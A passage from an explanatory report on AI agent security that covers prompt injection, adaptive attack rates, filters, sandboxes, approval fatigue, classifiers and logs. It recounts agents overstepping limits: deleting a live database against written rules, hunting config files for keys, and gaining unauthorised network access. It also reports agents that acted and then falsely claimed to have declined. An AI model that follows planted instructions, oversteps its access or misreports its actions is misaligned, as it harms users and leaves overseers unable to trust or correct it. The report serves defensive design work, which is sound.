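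The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly. Missing tools were the easiest of the eight categories, with an average of 67%, compared with about 56% when a tool failed during the job and 28% when two sources disagreed. In one task, a file listed its version as 2024 while the official registry listed it as 2025. The agent should have reported the conflict instead of writing the requested briefing.

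Agents often continued after seeing the problem. When the reason to stop emerged during the job, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the evidence. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made simulated $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. In 2.6% of all runs where the agent should have declined, it carried out the action and then claimed to have declined, which is another reason to compare the final message with the harness's log.

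Models generated the tasks, but three human reviewers each rated at least 94% of 100 sampled pairs as well designed. Each model attempted each task only once, and stronger models have appeared since. The scores are therefore more useful for showing where agents fail than for predicting how often a current agent will fail.

A harness can prevent some of these failures by checking for the required tools before the job starts and leaving irreversible steps until last. Seven models, for example, cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. For the monthly emails, the harness should confirm that the currency service, the database and the email service all respond, and finish every lookup before sending the first message. If the exchange rate is still uncertain after those lookups, the agent should send nothing and tell the owner which sources conflict.

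## Handling tool results that an attacker can write

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that a tool returns, and the model follows them. Unlike outdated exchange rates or missing rows, these instructions are deliberate. Retries and row counts don't help against them, because every tool has worked as intended.

### How planted text becomes an action

*AutoPI* (2026) divides a model's prompt into the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, and data such as web pages, documents and tool results. The model should follow the developer and the user, and treat the data only as material to work on. But it receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, and Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining prompt injection* that nothing inside that sequence sets the developer's instructions apart. Harnesses label the parts, but the labels are also just text, and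 the model follows them only as far as it has been trained to.

Suppose the dashboard's owner asks an agent to email each shop its monthly total. Each shop can fill in a notes field in its own profile, and one shop has written a note there asking any automated assistant to send every shop's figures to an address given in the note.

1. The agent queries the database for sales and contact details, and the result includes the note.
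2. The harness adds the result to the prompt.
3. The model takes the note for part of the job and requests an email to that address with all the totals.
4. The harness receives a valid call to a permitted tool and sends the email.
5. The agent sends the other emails and reports that the job is done, which is true.

This note changes what the agent does, which *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls an attack on the agent's control flow. An attack on the data flow doesn't change the agent's steps but feeds them false content, such as a wrong contact address for another shop. Most design defences work much better against control-flow attacks than against data-flow attacks.

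Coding agents read a lot of text that strangers can write, including bug reports, the comments on them and the documentation in downloaded packages. Installing a malicious package is worse than reading malicious text, because the package's code can run even if no text misleads the model, and only a sandbox limits the damage.

Even a tool's description can contain an attacker's instructions, because the harness puts every available tool's description into the prompt. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. The researchers offered a harmless-looking "random fact of the day" tool through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. The tool later changed its own description to include instructions about a separate, genuine tool for sending WhatsApp messages. The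 agent then used the WhatsApp tool to send the user's message history to a stranger. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, so a prompt asking for approval would not have helped. A harness can catch this trick by storing each description when the user approves it and refusing to load a changed one.

Attackers have begun to try this outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. SmarterArticles reports that Check Point, another security company, recorded a fivefold rise in detected injections between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Both reports describe attempts, and some of the rise may come from better detection.

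### When a hijacked agent can do serious harm

The theft in the example needed text that an outsider could write (the notes field), access to private data (the other shops' totals) and a way to send data out (the email tool). It would have failed if any one of these had been missing. An attack that deletes files or makes a payment doesn't need to send data out, so an agent that can take such actions is at risk as soon as it reads untrusted text.

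The agent's ability to send data out is the easiest of these to overlook. An agent without an email tool can still leak data by requesting a web page, because the address it requests can contain the data. Memory also makes the untrusted text harder to trace. If an agent stores a planted note and reads it back a month later, the task that goes wrong may involve no new outside content. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that poisoned memory was among four attacks that separate research teams published within ten days in July 2026.

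### Training the model to resist

A developer can train a model on examples of planted instructions and reward it for ignoring them. The model loses little usefulness as long as it can still tell when the user wants it to follow a document, such as a package's installation guide. This training doesn't guarantee that the model will resist every attack, so its value depends on how often attacks still succeed.

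Early benchmarks such as AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks from 2024, underestimated the risk of prompt injection because they used a small collection of attack texts written in advance. A real attacker who fails can try something else. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to the defence raised success rates against twelve popular defences from nearly 0% to over 90%.

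Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model. Attackers still succeeded against it 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much the answer still depends on the test. The table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. The filters in the last column are separate programs that inspect the model's inputs or outputs.

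| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacks | Attempts per scenario | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed, from public competitions | 15 | 1.0% | Not tested |
| Browser | Fixed, developed against an older Claude model | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Computer use | From an attacker trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Coding | From an attacker trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
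| Coding, stronger attacker | As above, with longer and more varied training | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

Gray Swan built the benchmark in the first row with government testers from the UK and the US. After 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer, and 24–53% of the time against most others. These rates can change when the benchmark's scenarios and attacks change. The Decoder's report on the launch of Claude Opus 5 gave the model's rate after 15 attempts as 2.0%. The later system card gives 4.8%, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added, but the later test also sent some requests to an older model.

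The coding tests are harsher than most real attacks because the attacker, a program called Shade, had practised on the same 40 scenarios. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every failure. But the first coding test was lenient in another way, because Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on Fable 5.1. An attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 itself might do better. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds that Shade's results are poorly suited to comparing models from different developers, because it learned on Claude models.

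*BrowseSafe++* (2026) adapted its attacks to each model separately. For each of 1,024 browser tasks, it tried the original planted text and then up to 63 revisions, stopping at the first success. Some attacks aimed only to change the agent's answer, and others aimed to change something in the application the agent was using. The table shows four of the seven models.

| Model | Original text | After adaptation | Answer attacks, adapted | Application attacks, adapted |
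|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

GPT-5.5 is more than twice as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 to adapted attacks, although it looks like the safest of the four models when tested only with the original attack text. A developer who chose a model by its score on fixed attacks could easily choose the wrong one. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were also much better at refusing to change something than at ignoring a false answer.

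Switching models offers limited protection. In 28% of the tasks, attacks succeeded against all seven models. Gray Swan retested 2,679 successful attacks on 13 models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had succeeded against weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

### Marking and filtering untrusted text

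A harness can also help the model by marking untrusted text in the prompt, a technique called spotlighting. It adds little overhead, but it gave little protection in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), which tested attacks that tamper with the user's task. The attack success rate fell from 23.2% to 22.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did not fall for Kimi K2.5. Spotlighting did not visibly reduce performance on ordinary tasks without an attack.

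Filters are a stronger defense. Anthropic uses one that inspects tool results before the model acts on them and another that blocks dangerous-looking tool calls. In the example, the first might catch the shop's note and the second the email with everyone's totals. An attack has to get past both, which helps if they make different mistakes. Filter quality varies a lot between versions. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the old filters and 1.4% with improved ones.

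Even a good filter mostly delays a persistent attacker. In the stronger coding test, filtering tool results cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8%, but the attacker still got through in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filter. At 12.8%, an attacker needs about eight attempts on average. The filter is much more useful if the harness also counts blocked attempts and stops reading from a source that keeps producing them.

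Filters also flag harmless results, and because attacks are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than detected attacks. Suppose one tool result in 1,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 90% of those and flags 0.5% of harmless results. Out of 100,000 results, it catches 90 attacks and raises about 500 false alarms. If each alarm stops the job, users will soon want the filter switched off. Technical documents about security would probably be wrongly flagged most often, since they quote the kind of text the filter looks for.

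One guardrail can also undermine another. Fable 5.1 has a separate filter that sends requests related to hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to the older model. These included every successful attack, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, because the filter had removed the requests that looked most like hacking, which may have included the best attacks. Even so, a developer who measures only the main model will miss the weakest part of the system.

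### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, splits the work between two models instead of relying on one to resist malicious instructions in tool results. One model plans without ever seeing what the tools return, while the other reads the untrusted content but makes no decisions.

For the monthly emails, the planner would receive only the owner's request and write a short program that fetches the list of shops, fetches each shop's total, and sends each total to that shop's address. If a step needs something from free text, such as a contact's name from the notes field, the program passes the text to the reader and gets the name back as a value. The shop's note can no longer add an email to the job, because the only model that reads it has no tools and the program was complete before the reader received the note.

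The reader can still return a false value, so the separation alone does not stop an attack on the data flow. In CaMeL, the software that runs the program therefore also labels each value with its source and checks the labels before each tool call. A rule might allow a shop's total to go only to the address the owner registered for that shop. If the note causes the reader to return a different address, the label shows that it came from the notes field, and the harness blocks the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that merely permits email, where an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

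If the rules are right and the software enforces them correctly, this protection holds however persuasive the planted text is, which no trained model or filter can offer. But someone has to write rules for every tool, and a rule that is too loose lets data out without any sign of failure. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also argues that the restricted Python the planner writes keeps features that make information hard to track, which prevents strong guarantees about where it flows. Rules about addresses also can't stop the reader from following planted instructions to summarise a document falsely.

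The loss of usefulness depends on the task. An agent that sends monthly totals can follow a fixed plan and loses almost no usefulness. When an agent repairs a bug, its next step depends on the error message, which the planner isn't allowed to see. Strict separation would therefore remove the feedback that makes a coding agent useful. A compromise is to let the planner see only results with little room for instructions, such as an exit code or the number of failed tests. An attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer can choose between two branches that the planner wrote, but can't add a third. This compromise leaves the agent with much less information for repairing code. In earlier experiments, agents repaired fewer of their mistakes when the harness withheld details as small as the names of the failing tests.

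Tracking where data came from can make an agent less useful. Once an agent has mixed a stranger's comment into a report, the whole report counts as untrusted, and so does anything based on it. In a long job, most values can end up untrusted, and the harness then has to block useful actions or keep asking the user for permission.

### Removing one of the conditions

It is often simpler to arrange the job so that the three conditions never occur together. For the monthly emails, the query could leave out the notes field, since the job doesn't need it. If the notes did matter, one agent could read them without access to sales figures or email, while ordinary code sends the totals to registered addresses. A coding agent that reads bug reports from strangers can work on a copy of the project that contains no passwords or customer data, with no network access except to an approved list of packages.

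Each arrangement prevents a particular kind of theft for as long as the condition stays removed, whatever the model does, but it also limits what the agent can do. A research assistant that can't open new web pages is of little use, so it is better to remove its access to private data. An assistant that answers a person's email is harder to protect because it has to read strangers' messages, know the owner's affairs and send replies. The owner has to give up some automation, for example by letting the agent draft replies but sending them personally.

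Developers also tend to restore one of the three conditions without noticing. An agent that was safe with access to one folder becomes dangerous when someone connects a calendar that strangers can send invitations to. The conditions therefore need rechecking whenever someone adds a tool.

### Better models or better system design

Some people expect better models to contain the problem. The Decoder's report on the launch of Opus 5 suggested that the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers, since no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test included. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1.

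Others hold that a model that reads instructions and data in one stream can never be fully safe. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* argues that attackers will use better models too, and found that more capable models were better at coordinating to write adaptive attacks.

More capable models have not been consistently better at resisting attacks either. In *INFUSE* (2026), 19.6% of attack runs succeeded on average, but the rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and only 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested older models and found that attempts to override the model's task succeeded 40.5% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 16.0% on the 72-billion-parameter version. But attacks that resembled ordinary user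 requests worked more often on the larger model, at 37.0% compared with 28.3%. Models that are better at following instructions may also be more likely to follow those planted by an attacker.

The published figures are too uneven to show how fast the industry is improving. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of use, OpenAI reported a single score against known attacks, and Google reported nothing for Gemini.

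The case for relying on better models is strongest where an attacker gets few attempts and a success does little harm. It is weaker for agents that many people use, because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. On the fixed benchmark, a single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeds 0.1% of the time. If each email has that chance of success and the outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent follows the attacker's instructions. A developer who can't accept that risk needs a design that prevents the damage even when an agent follows those instructions.

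That design will not protect the agent's answers. CaMeL's rules can stop an email or a payment, but a user who asks for a summary of a web page still has to rely on the model that reads it to resist attacks. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks on the answer also succeeded more often than any other kind. Developers can already rely on system design to control what the agent does, but users should check anything important it reports from untrusted sources against a source that the attacker could not have written.

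## Limiting what the agent can do: permissions, sandboxes and approvals

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists three reasons an agent might do damage besides an attacker's planted note. The agent may misjudge what an action will affect, do more than the user wanted in order to finish the job, or pursue a goal of its own. In incidents from Anthropic's internal log, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared project, and another tried to restructure a live database.

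Limits on actions help in all these cases because they don't depend on why the model requested the action. Suppose the dashboard's owner lets an agent maintain the whole system, from editing the code to putting new versions online. It makes sense for the owner to start with limits that hold whatever the model does, and leave only the remaining actions for people and classifiers to judge.

### Credentials

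NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that coding agents run commands with the same permissions as their user. An agent on the owner's laptop can therefore use any credential saved there, meaning any password, key or token that a service accepts as permission for a request. This includes the credentials for the sales database and the company that hosts the website.

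Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. To calculate growth figures, the agent has to read sales records but not change them, so the owner can give it a read-only database account. The database would then reject a command to delete the records, whether it came from a mistake or an attack.

This works only if the credential is as weak as the owner thinks and the agent can't get a stronger one. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys. The project folder should therefore contain no credentials that the job doesn't need.

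The harness can also keep a credential away from the agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code does this for Git, the program that records a project's history. The agent's environment holds only a restricted pass. A program outside that environment checks the pass and the branch the agent is trying to change, then adds the real credential and forwards the request. A hijacked agent can't steal the real credential, although it can still send bad code to the permitted branch.

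Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* shows why limiting an agent's access matters even with a well-trained model. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher persuaded a colleague to run a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step asked Claude Code to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, a filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes would not catch it. Blocking access to either the credentials or the outside address would have stopped the theft.

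### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and accounts a program can reach. On a laptop, the operating system can enforce these restrictions on every command the agent runs and every program those commands start, including scripts the agent has just written.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. An agent with free network access can send out any private file it can read, and an agent that can change any file can regain network access by altering the programs or settings that confine it.

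Some files inside the project need protection too. By default, the code editor Zed stops its agent from writing outside the project, using the network or changing the `.git` folder. Git can run scripts stored in that folder, so an agent could otherwise leave a script there that later runs outside the sandbox.

Makers of coding agents mostly measure how much sandboxes reduce interruptions. Anthropic's staff saw 84% fewer permission requests with a sandbox. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that sandboxed agents in the editor Cursor stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that a third of requests on supported systems ran in a sandbox. These figures don't show how much harm the sandboxes prevented, and a sandbox with looser rules would also interrupt users less.

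Cursor's agents at first kept repeating commands that the sandbox had blocked. They recovered much better once the error message included the restriction responsible and, in some cases, a suggestion to ask for permission.

A sandbox does not prevent harmful uses of what it permits. Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork could contact only approved internet addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher demonstrated an attack in which a malicious file contained instructions and the attacker's own key for that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the upload, as designed, because the address was on the approved list. Anthropic concluded that approving an address also approves everything an agent can do there, and it now rejects requests that carry any key except the one issued for that session.

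Another flaw was that Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A downloaded project could therefore run an attacker's command as soon as someone opened it, before any protection had started. Both flaws were in software that Anthropic had written, while the widely used isolation tools underneath did not fail. A developer building a harness should probably use an established sandbox and add as little as possible to it.

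Sandbox coverage also varies by operating system. Cursor's sandbox on Windows runs inside WSL2, a Linux environment, and Zed has no sandbox for Windows command shells outside WSL.

### Actions that can be undone

The agent has to leave the sandbox to put a new version of the dashboard online. The owner can accept more mistakes in that step if one command restores the old version. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents and judged only 0.8% irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is rough because Claude saw each call in isolation. If it is about right, a developer can practically handle irreversible actions individually, though a million calls would still include about 8,000 of them.

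A service can make many of these actions reversible. It can hide deleted data for two days before erasing it, or hold an email for ten minutes before sending it. Backups need to be in a separate account whose credentials the agent doesn't have. Otherwise, one command can destroy both the data and its backups.

An undo period helps only if it applies to every way of performing the action and someone notices the mistake in time. The hosting company Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours when customers requested them through its website, but not when a program sent the same request. On 13 April 2026, the customer antjanlaban reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong storage volume that way, and that it held the company's live data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Eleven days later, an agent sent the same kind of request for another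 customer.

Undo periods do nothing for a leak, since nobody can recall a file that a stranger has already copied.

### Human approval

A harness can hold an action until a person approves it. In principle this can stop any harmful action, but only if the person reads the request, understands it and is still paying attention after many harmless ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Careful users would also do this if nearly all requests were harmless, so an experiment in the same article is better evidence of carelessness. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more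 requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful with real projects. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start. But even if real users were three times as attentive, they would miss more than half of such commands.

Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed any Python program to run. A Python program can delete files or send data, so such a rule permits almost anything. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff had the same kind of rule.

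Experienced users tend to rely less on approvals and more on interrupting the agent. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had run 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Watching and interrupting can work well when an agent drifts slowly off course, but not when it deletes a database in a few seconds.

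People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though some of the plan rejections were presumably about design and not safety. The owner should therefore reserve approvals for the few actions that can't be undone, and each request should describe the action's effect, because "Email 250 shops" is easier to judge than the command that does it. For the most serious actions, the service itself should require a confirmation that the agent can't complete, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

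### Automatic classifiers

A classifier is a separate program, usually another model, that allows or blocks each action before it runs. Anthropic's version for Claude Code, called auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit the project without review, and sends most other actions, such as shell commands, to the classifier. A fast first stage is instructed to block when in doubt, and a second stage reasons through the actions the first one flagged.

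The classifier's input includes the user's messages and the proposed commands but leaves out the agent's explanations, which might mislead the classifier, and the tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's Codex that reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's agents, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

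*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, used requests with a clear aim but unclear scope, such as an instruction to clean up old branches. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 128 such requests led to 253 actions that changed something. A model then judged which actions went too far, with human checks.

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
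|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, actions from Anthropic's real sessions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, the commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, independent test with vague requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Codex reviewer, artificial cases of overreach | 9.7% | 0.9% of actions that users had approved |

The 17% comes from only 52 harmful actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The independent result is much worse, partly because 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. The classifier doesn't review edits to project files, so an agent can sometimes edit a file to get the same effect as a command that would have been blocked. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the harmful actions that did reach it.

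That fits Anthropic's own analysis, where in most of the misses examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Classifiers therefore seem good at detecting dangerous commands but poor at determining how much a vague request permits. A user can reduce the problem by naming the three branches to delete instead of asking for a clean-up. The independent test used an early version, and its results depend on how strictly the judge interpreted each request.

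Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, the comparison and the experiment together make a fair case that auto mode is safer than the way most people handle permission requests. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

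Auto mode became the default for most individual and small-team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made it the default on every plan, and settings inside a downloaded project can't turn it on.

### Why rare harm produces so many false alarms

Suppose an organisation's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It misses 10 harmful actions and catches 90, but it also flags 1% of 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 10,000. By Bayes' rule, the same rule that gives the worth of a passing test,

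share of flagged actions that are harmful = 90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

Someone who reviewed every flag would see about 111 false alarms for each real one. If that person were no more attentive than Anthropic's testers, they would stop only 12 of the 90 harmful actions that the classifier flagged.

Lowering the false-alarm rate usually means missing more harmful actions. Auto mode's first stage, used alone, missed 6.6% of harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. In the example, that would mean about 7 misses and 85,000 false alarms. Adding the second stage would result in 17 misses and 4,000 false alarms, so it would let through about ten more harmful actions and avoid 81,000 interruptions. That is worthwhile only if a missed harmful action does less damage than about 8,000 false alarms, which is probably true if the action deletes a draft but not if it deletes a customer database.

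A sandbox can reduce false alarms without this trade-off. If 92.8% of actions stay inside it, as in OpenAI's sample, only 72,000 of every million need review, and a 1% error rate produces about 720 false alarms. This is an improvement only if the actions inside the sandbox are harmless, because the classifier no longer checks them.

The harness can also return the refusal to the agent instead of alerting a person, so that after a false alarm the agent just tries again. But an agent attempting a harmful action can also try again. If the classifier misses 10% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, an agent that tries three versions of the same action will get at least one through 27% of the time. Claude Code therefore asks the user after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session.

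### Logs

A log records each tool call, its result, the credential used and any decision by a person or classifier. It lets someone halt an agent that is going wrong and work out afterwards what the agent did, though it doesn't stop anything by itself.

The sooner a log review flags a problem, the more harm it can prevent. AiNews reports that OpenAI uses a model to review the records of tens of millions of internal coding-agent runs and flag problems within 30 minutes. That is fast enough to catch an agent that spends hours working around a restriction, but too slow to stop one that deletes a database in seconds.

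Reviewers also have to know what to look for, because a data leak through a permitted service appears in the log only as a successful, authorised request. Isolation can hide activity too. Companies that used Cowork found that their security software could not monitor what happened inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic's remedy is a log that administrators can retrieve later, which doesn't provide live monitoring.

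The log has to be stored where the agent can't change it, because monitoring depends on intact records. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, 25 cases involved both overstepping and deception. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all, because none of the agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased its records.

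### Three sets of incidents

The table shows how mistaken assumptions and missing limits combined in three sets of incidents that came to light in 2026. The agents' assumptions are inferred from their actions and text.

| Incident | What the agent assumed | What it could reach | What was missing or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April | Deleting a volume would affect only a test environment | Everything in the company's hosting account | A narrow credential, an undo period and a confirmation step |
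| 48,000 deleted files, September | Links to live folders were ordinary test folders | The live project and its Git history | File isolation and a remote backup |
| Anthropic's security tests, disclosed July to September | The systems it found were part of the exercise | The open internet | Network isolation; the usual safeguards were off |

Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem during routine work in a test environment. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using a Railway token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses. Nine seconds after the agent sent a single request, the live database was gone, and the backups seemed to be gone too.

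The project's written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked. The agent quoted such a rule in an explanation that Crane calls a confession. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be limited to the test environment. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model writes it afterwards in reply to a question. But the deletion shows that a rule in the prompt did not stop the agent.

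Railway's account differs from Crane's on two points. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but admits the website didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the newest usable backup was three months old. Railway kept separate disaster backups and recovered the data, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both sides confirm this. Crane and Railway agree that the token was too powerful and that the deletion took effect immediately. Railway now delays such deletions by 48 hours however the request arrives.

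Far less is known about the deletion of 48,000 files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* attributes the story to a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. The developer wrote that Claude Code had removed 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained links to folders elsewhere on the machine. It treated the links as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they pointed to. The damage also made the Git history unrecoverable, and other developers criticised the lack of a remote copy.

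If the account is right, a sandbox limited to the test folder could have prevented the loss, but only if it checked where each link led. In its description of Cowork, Anthropic warns that a sandbox can let an agent out of the permitted folder if it approves a path before following the links in it. A copy of the project on another machine would have helped whatever caused the loss.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking, as is usual in such tests, and the prompts did not specify which systems were in scope.

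Anthropic first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had kept writing that everything was simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence to the contrary and had acted recklessly. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. These conclusions are Anthropic's assessment of its own models, and it has asked METR to investigate independently.

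Anthropic believes that proper network isolation would have prevented all of these incidents. It also tested other safeguards on the three it had studied in depth. Auto mode would have blocked two of them. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the worst one, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. This supports hiding the agent's explanations from a classifier, as auto mode does.

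### What case reports cannot show

A single well-documented case can prove that a weakness exists. The PocketOS incident showed that one misplaced token could delete a company's live database, and Railway fixed the weakness without waiting for another agent to make the same mistake. The earlier deletion by antjanlaban had already shown that there was no undo period.

Counting such cases doesn't show how often they happen, because nobody knows how many agents did similar work without trouble. Public reports also overrepresent dramatic losses and people willing to describe them. A company may keep a leak secret or never discover it, and actions that a sandbox blocks seldom make the news. A rise in reports may therefore come from more agents, more attention or more dangerous behaviour.

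Incident databases inherit these problems and can add their own errors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry, records significant data loss and the deletion of all backups. A total of losses from such entries would include data that Railway later recovered.

Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as the four. These figures don't give the risk of a serious incident in an ordinary job, because the transcripts covered many kinds of work and the danger in the four tests came from a misconfiguration. The search could also have missed cases. An earlier scan of 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident because it left out the set that contained it.

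To estimate how often agents cause harm, researchers would need to know how many comparable runs there were, what access each agent had and which harmful attempts guardrails blocked. Companies rarely publish all three together. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the wider field yet has a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour.

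## Deciding what an agent may do in high-risk settings

Hospitals, power companies and banks can't look up an agent's accident rate before using it, so they have to judge each action by the damage a mistake could do and what would catch the mistake in time.

In software repair, an agent can run a test many times before anyone uses the code, and the owner can usually restore the old version. In other fields, the result that matters may come too late. A doctor may learn only weeks later whether a treatment worked, and even then the patient might have recovered without it. A grid operator can simulate a switching order first, but the simulation may rely on a wrong measurement. No test can predict exactly how a patient will react to a drug, and nobody can take the drug back once it is given. The remaining checks mostly cover the preparation, such as whether an order names the right patient.

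| Setting | Check available before the action | What it can miss | Limit advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical care | Rules on identity, dose and required tests; review by a person or model | Whether the treatment suits the patient | The agent drafts orders and a clinician reviews them |
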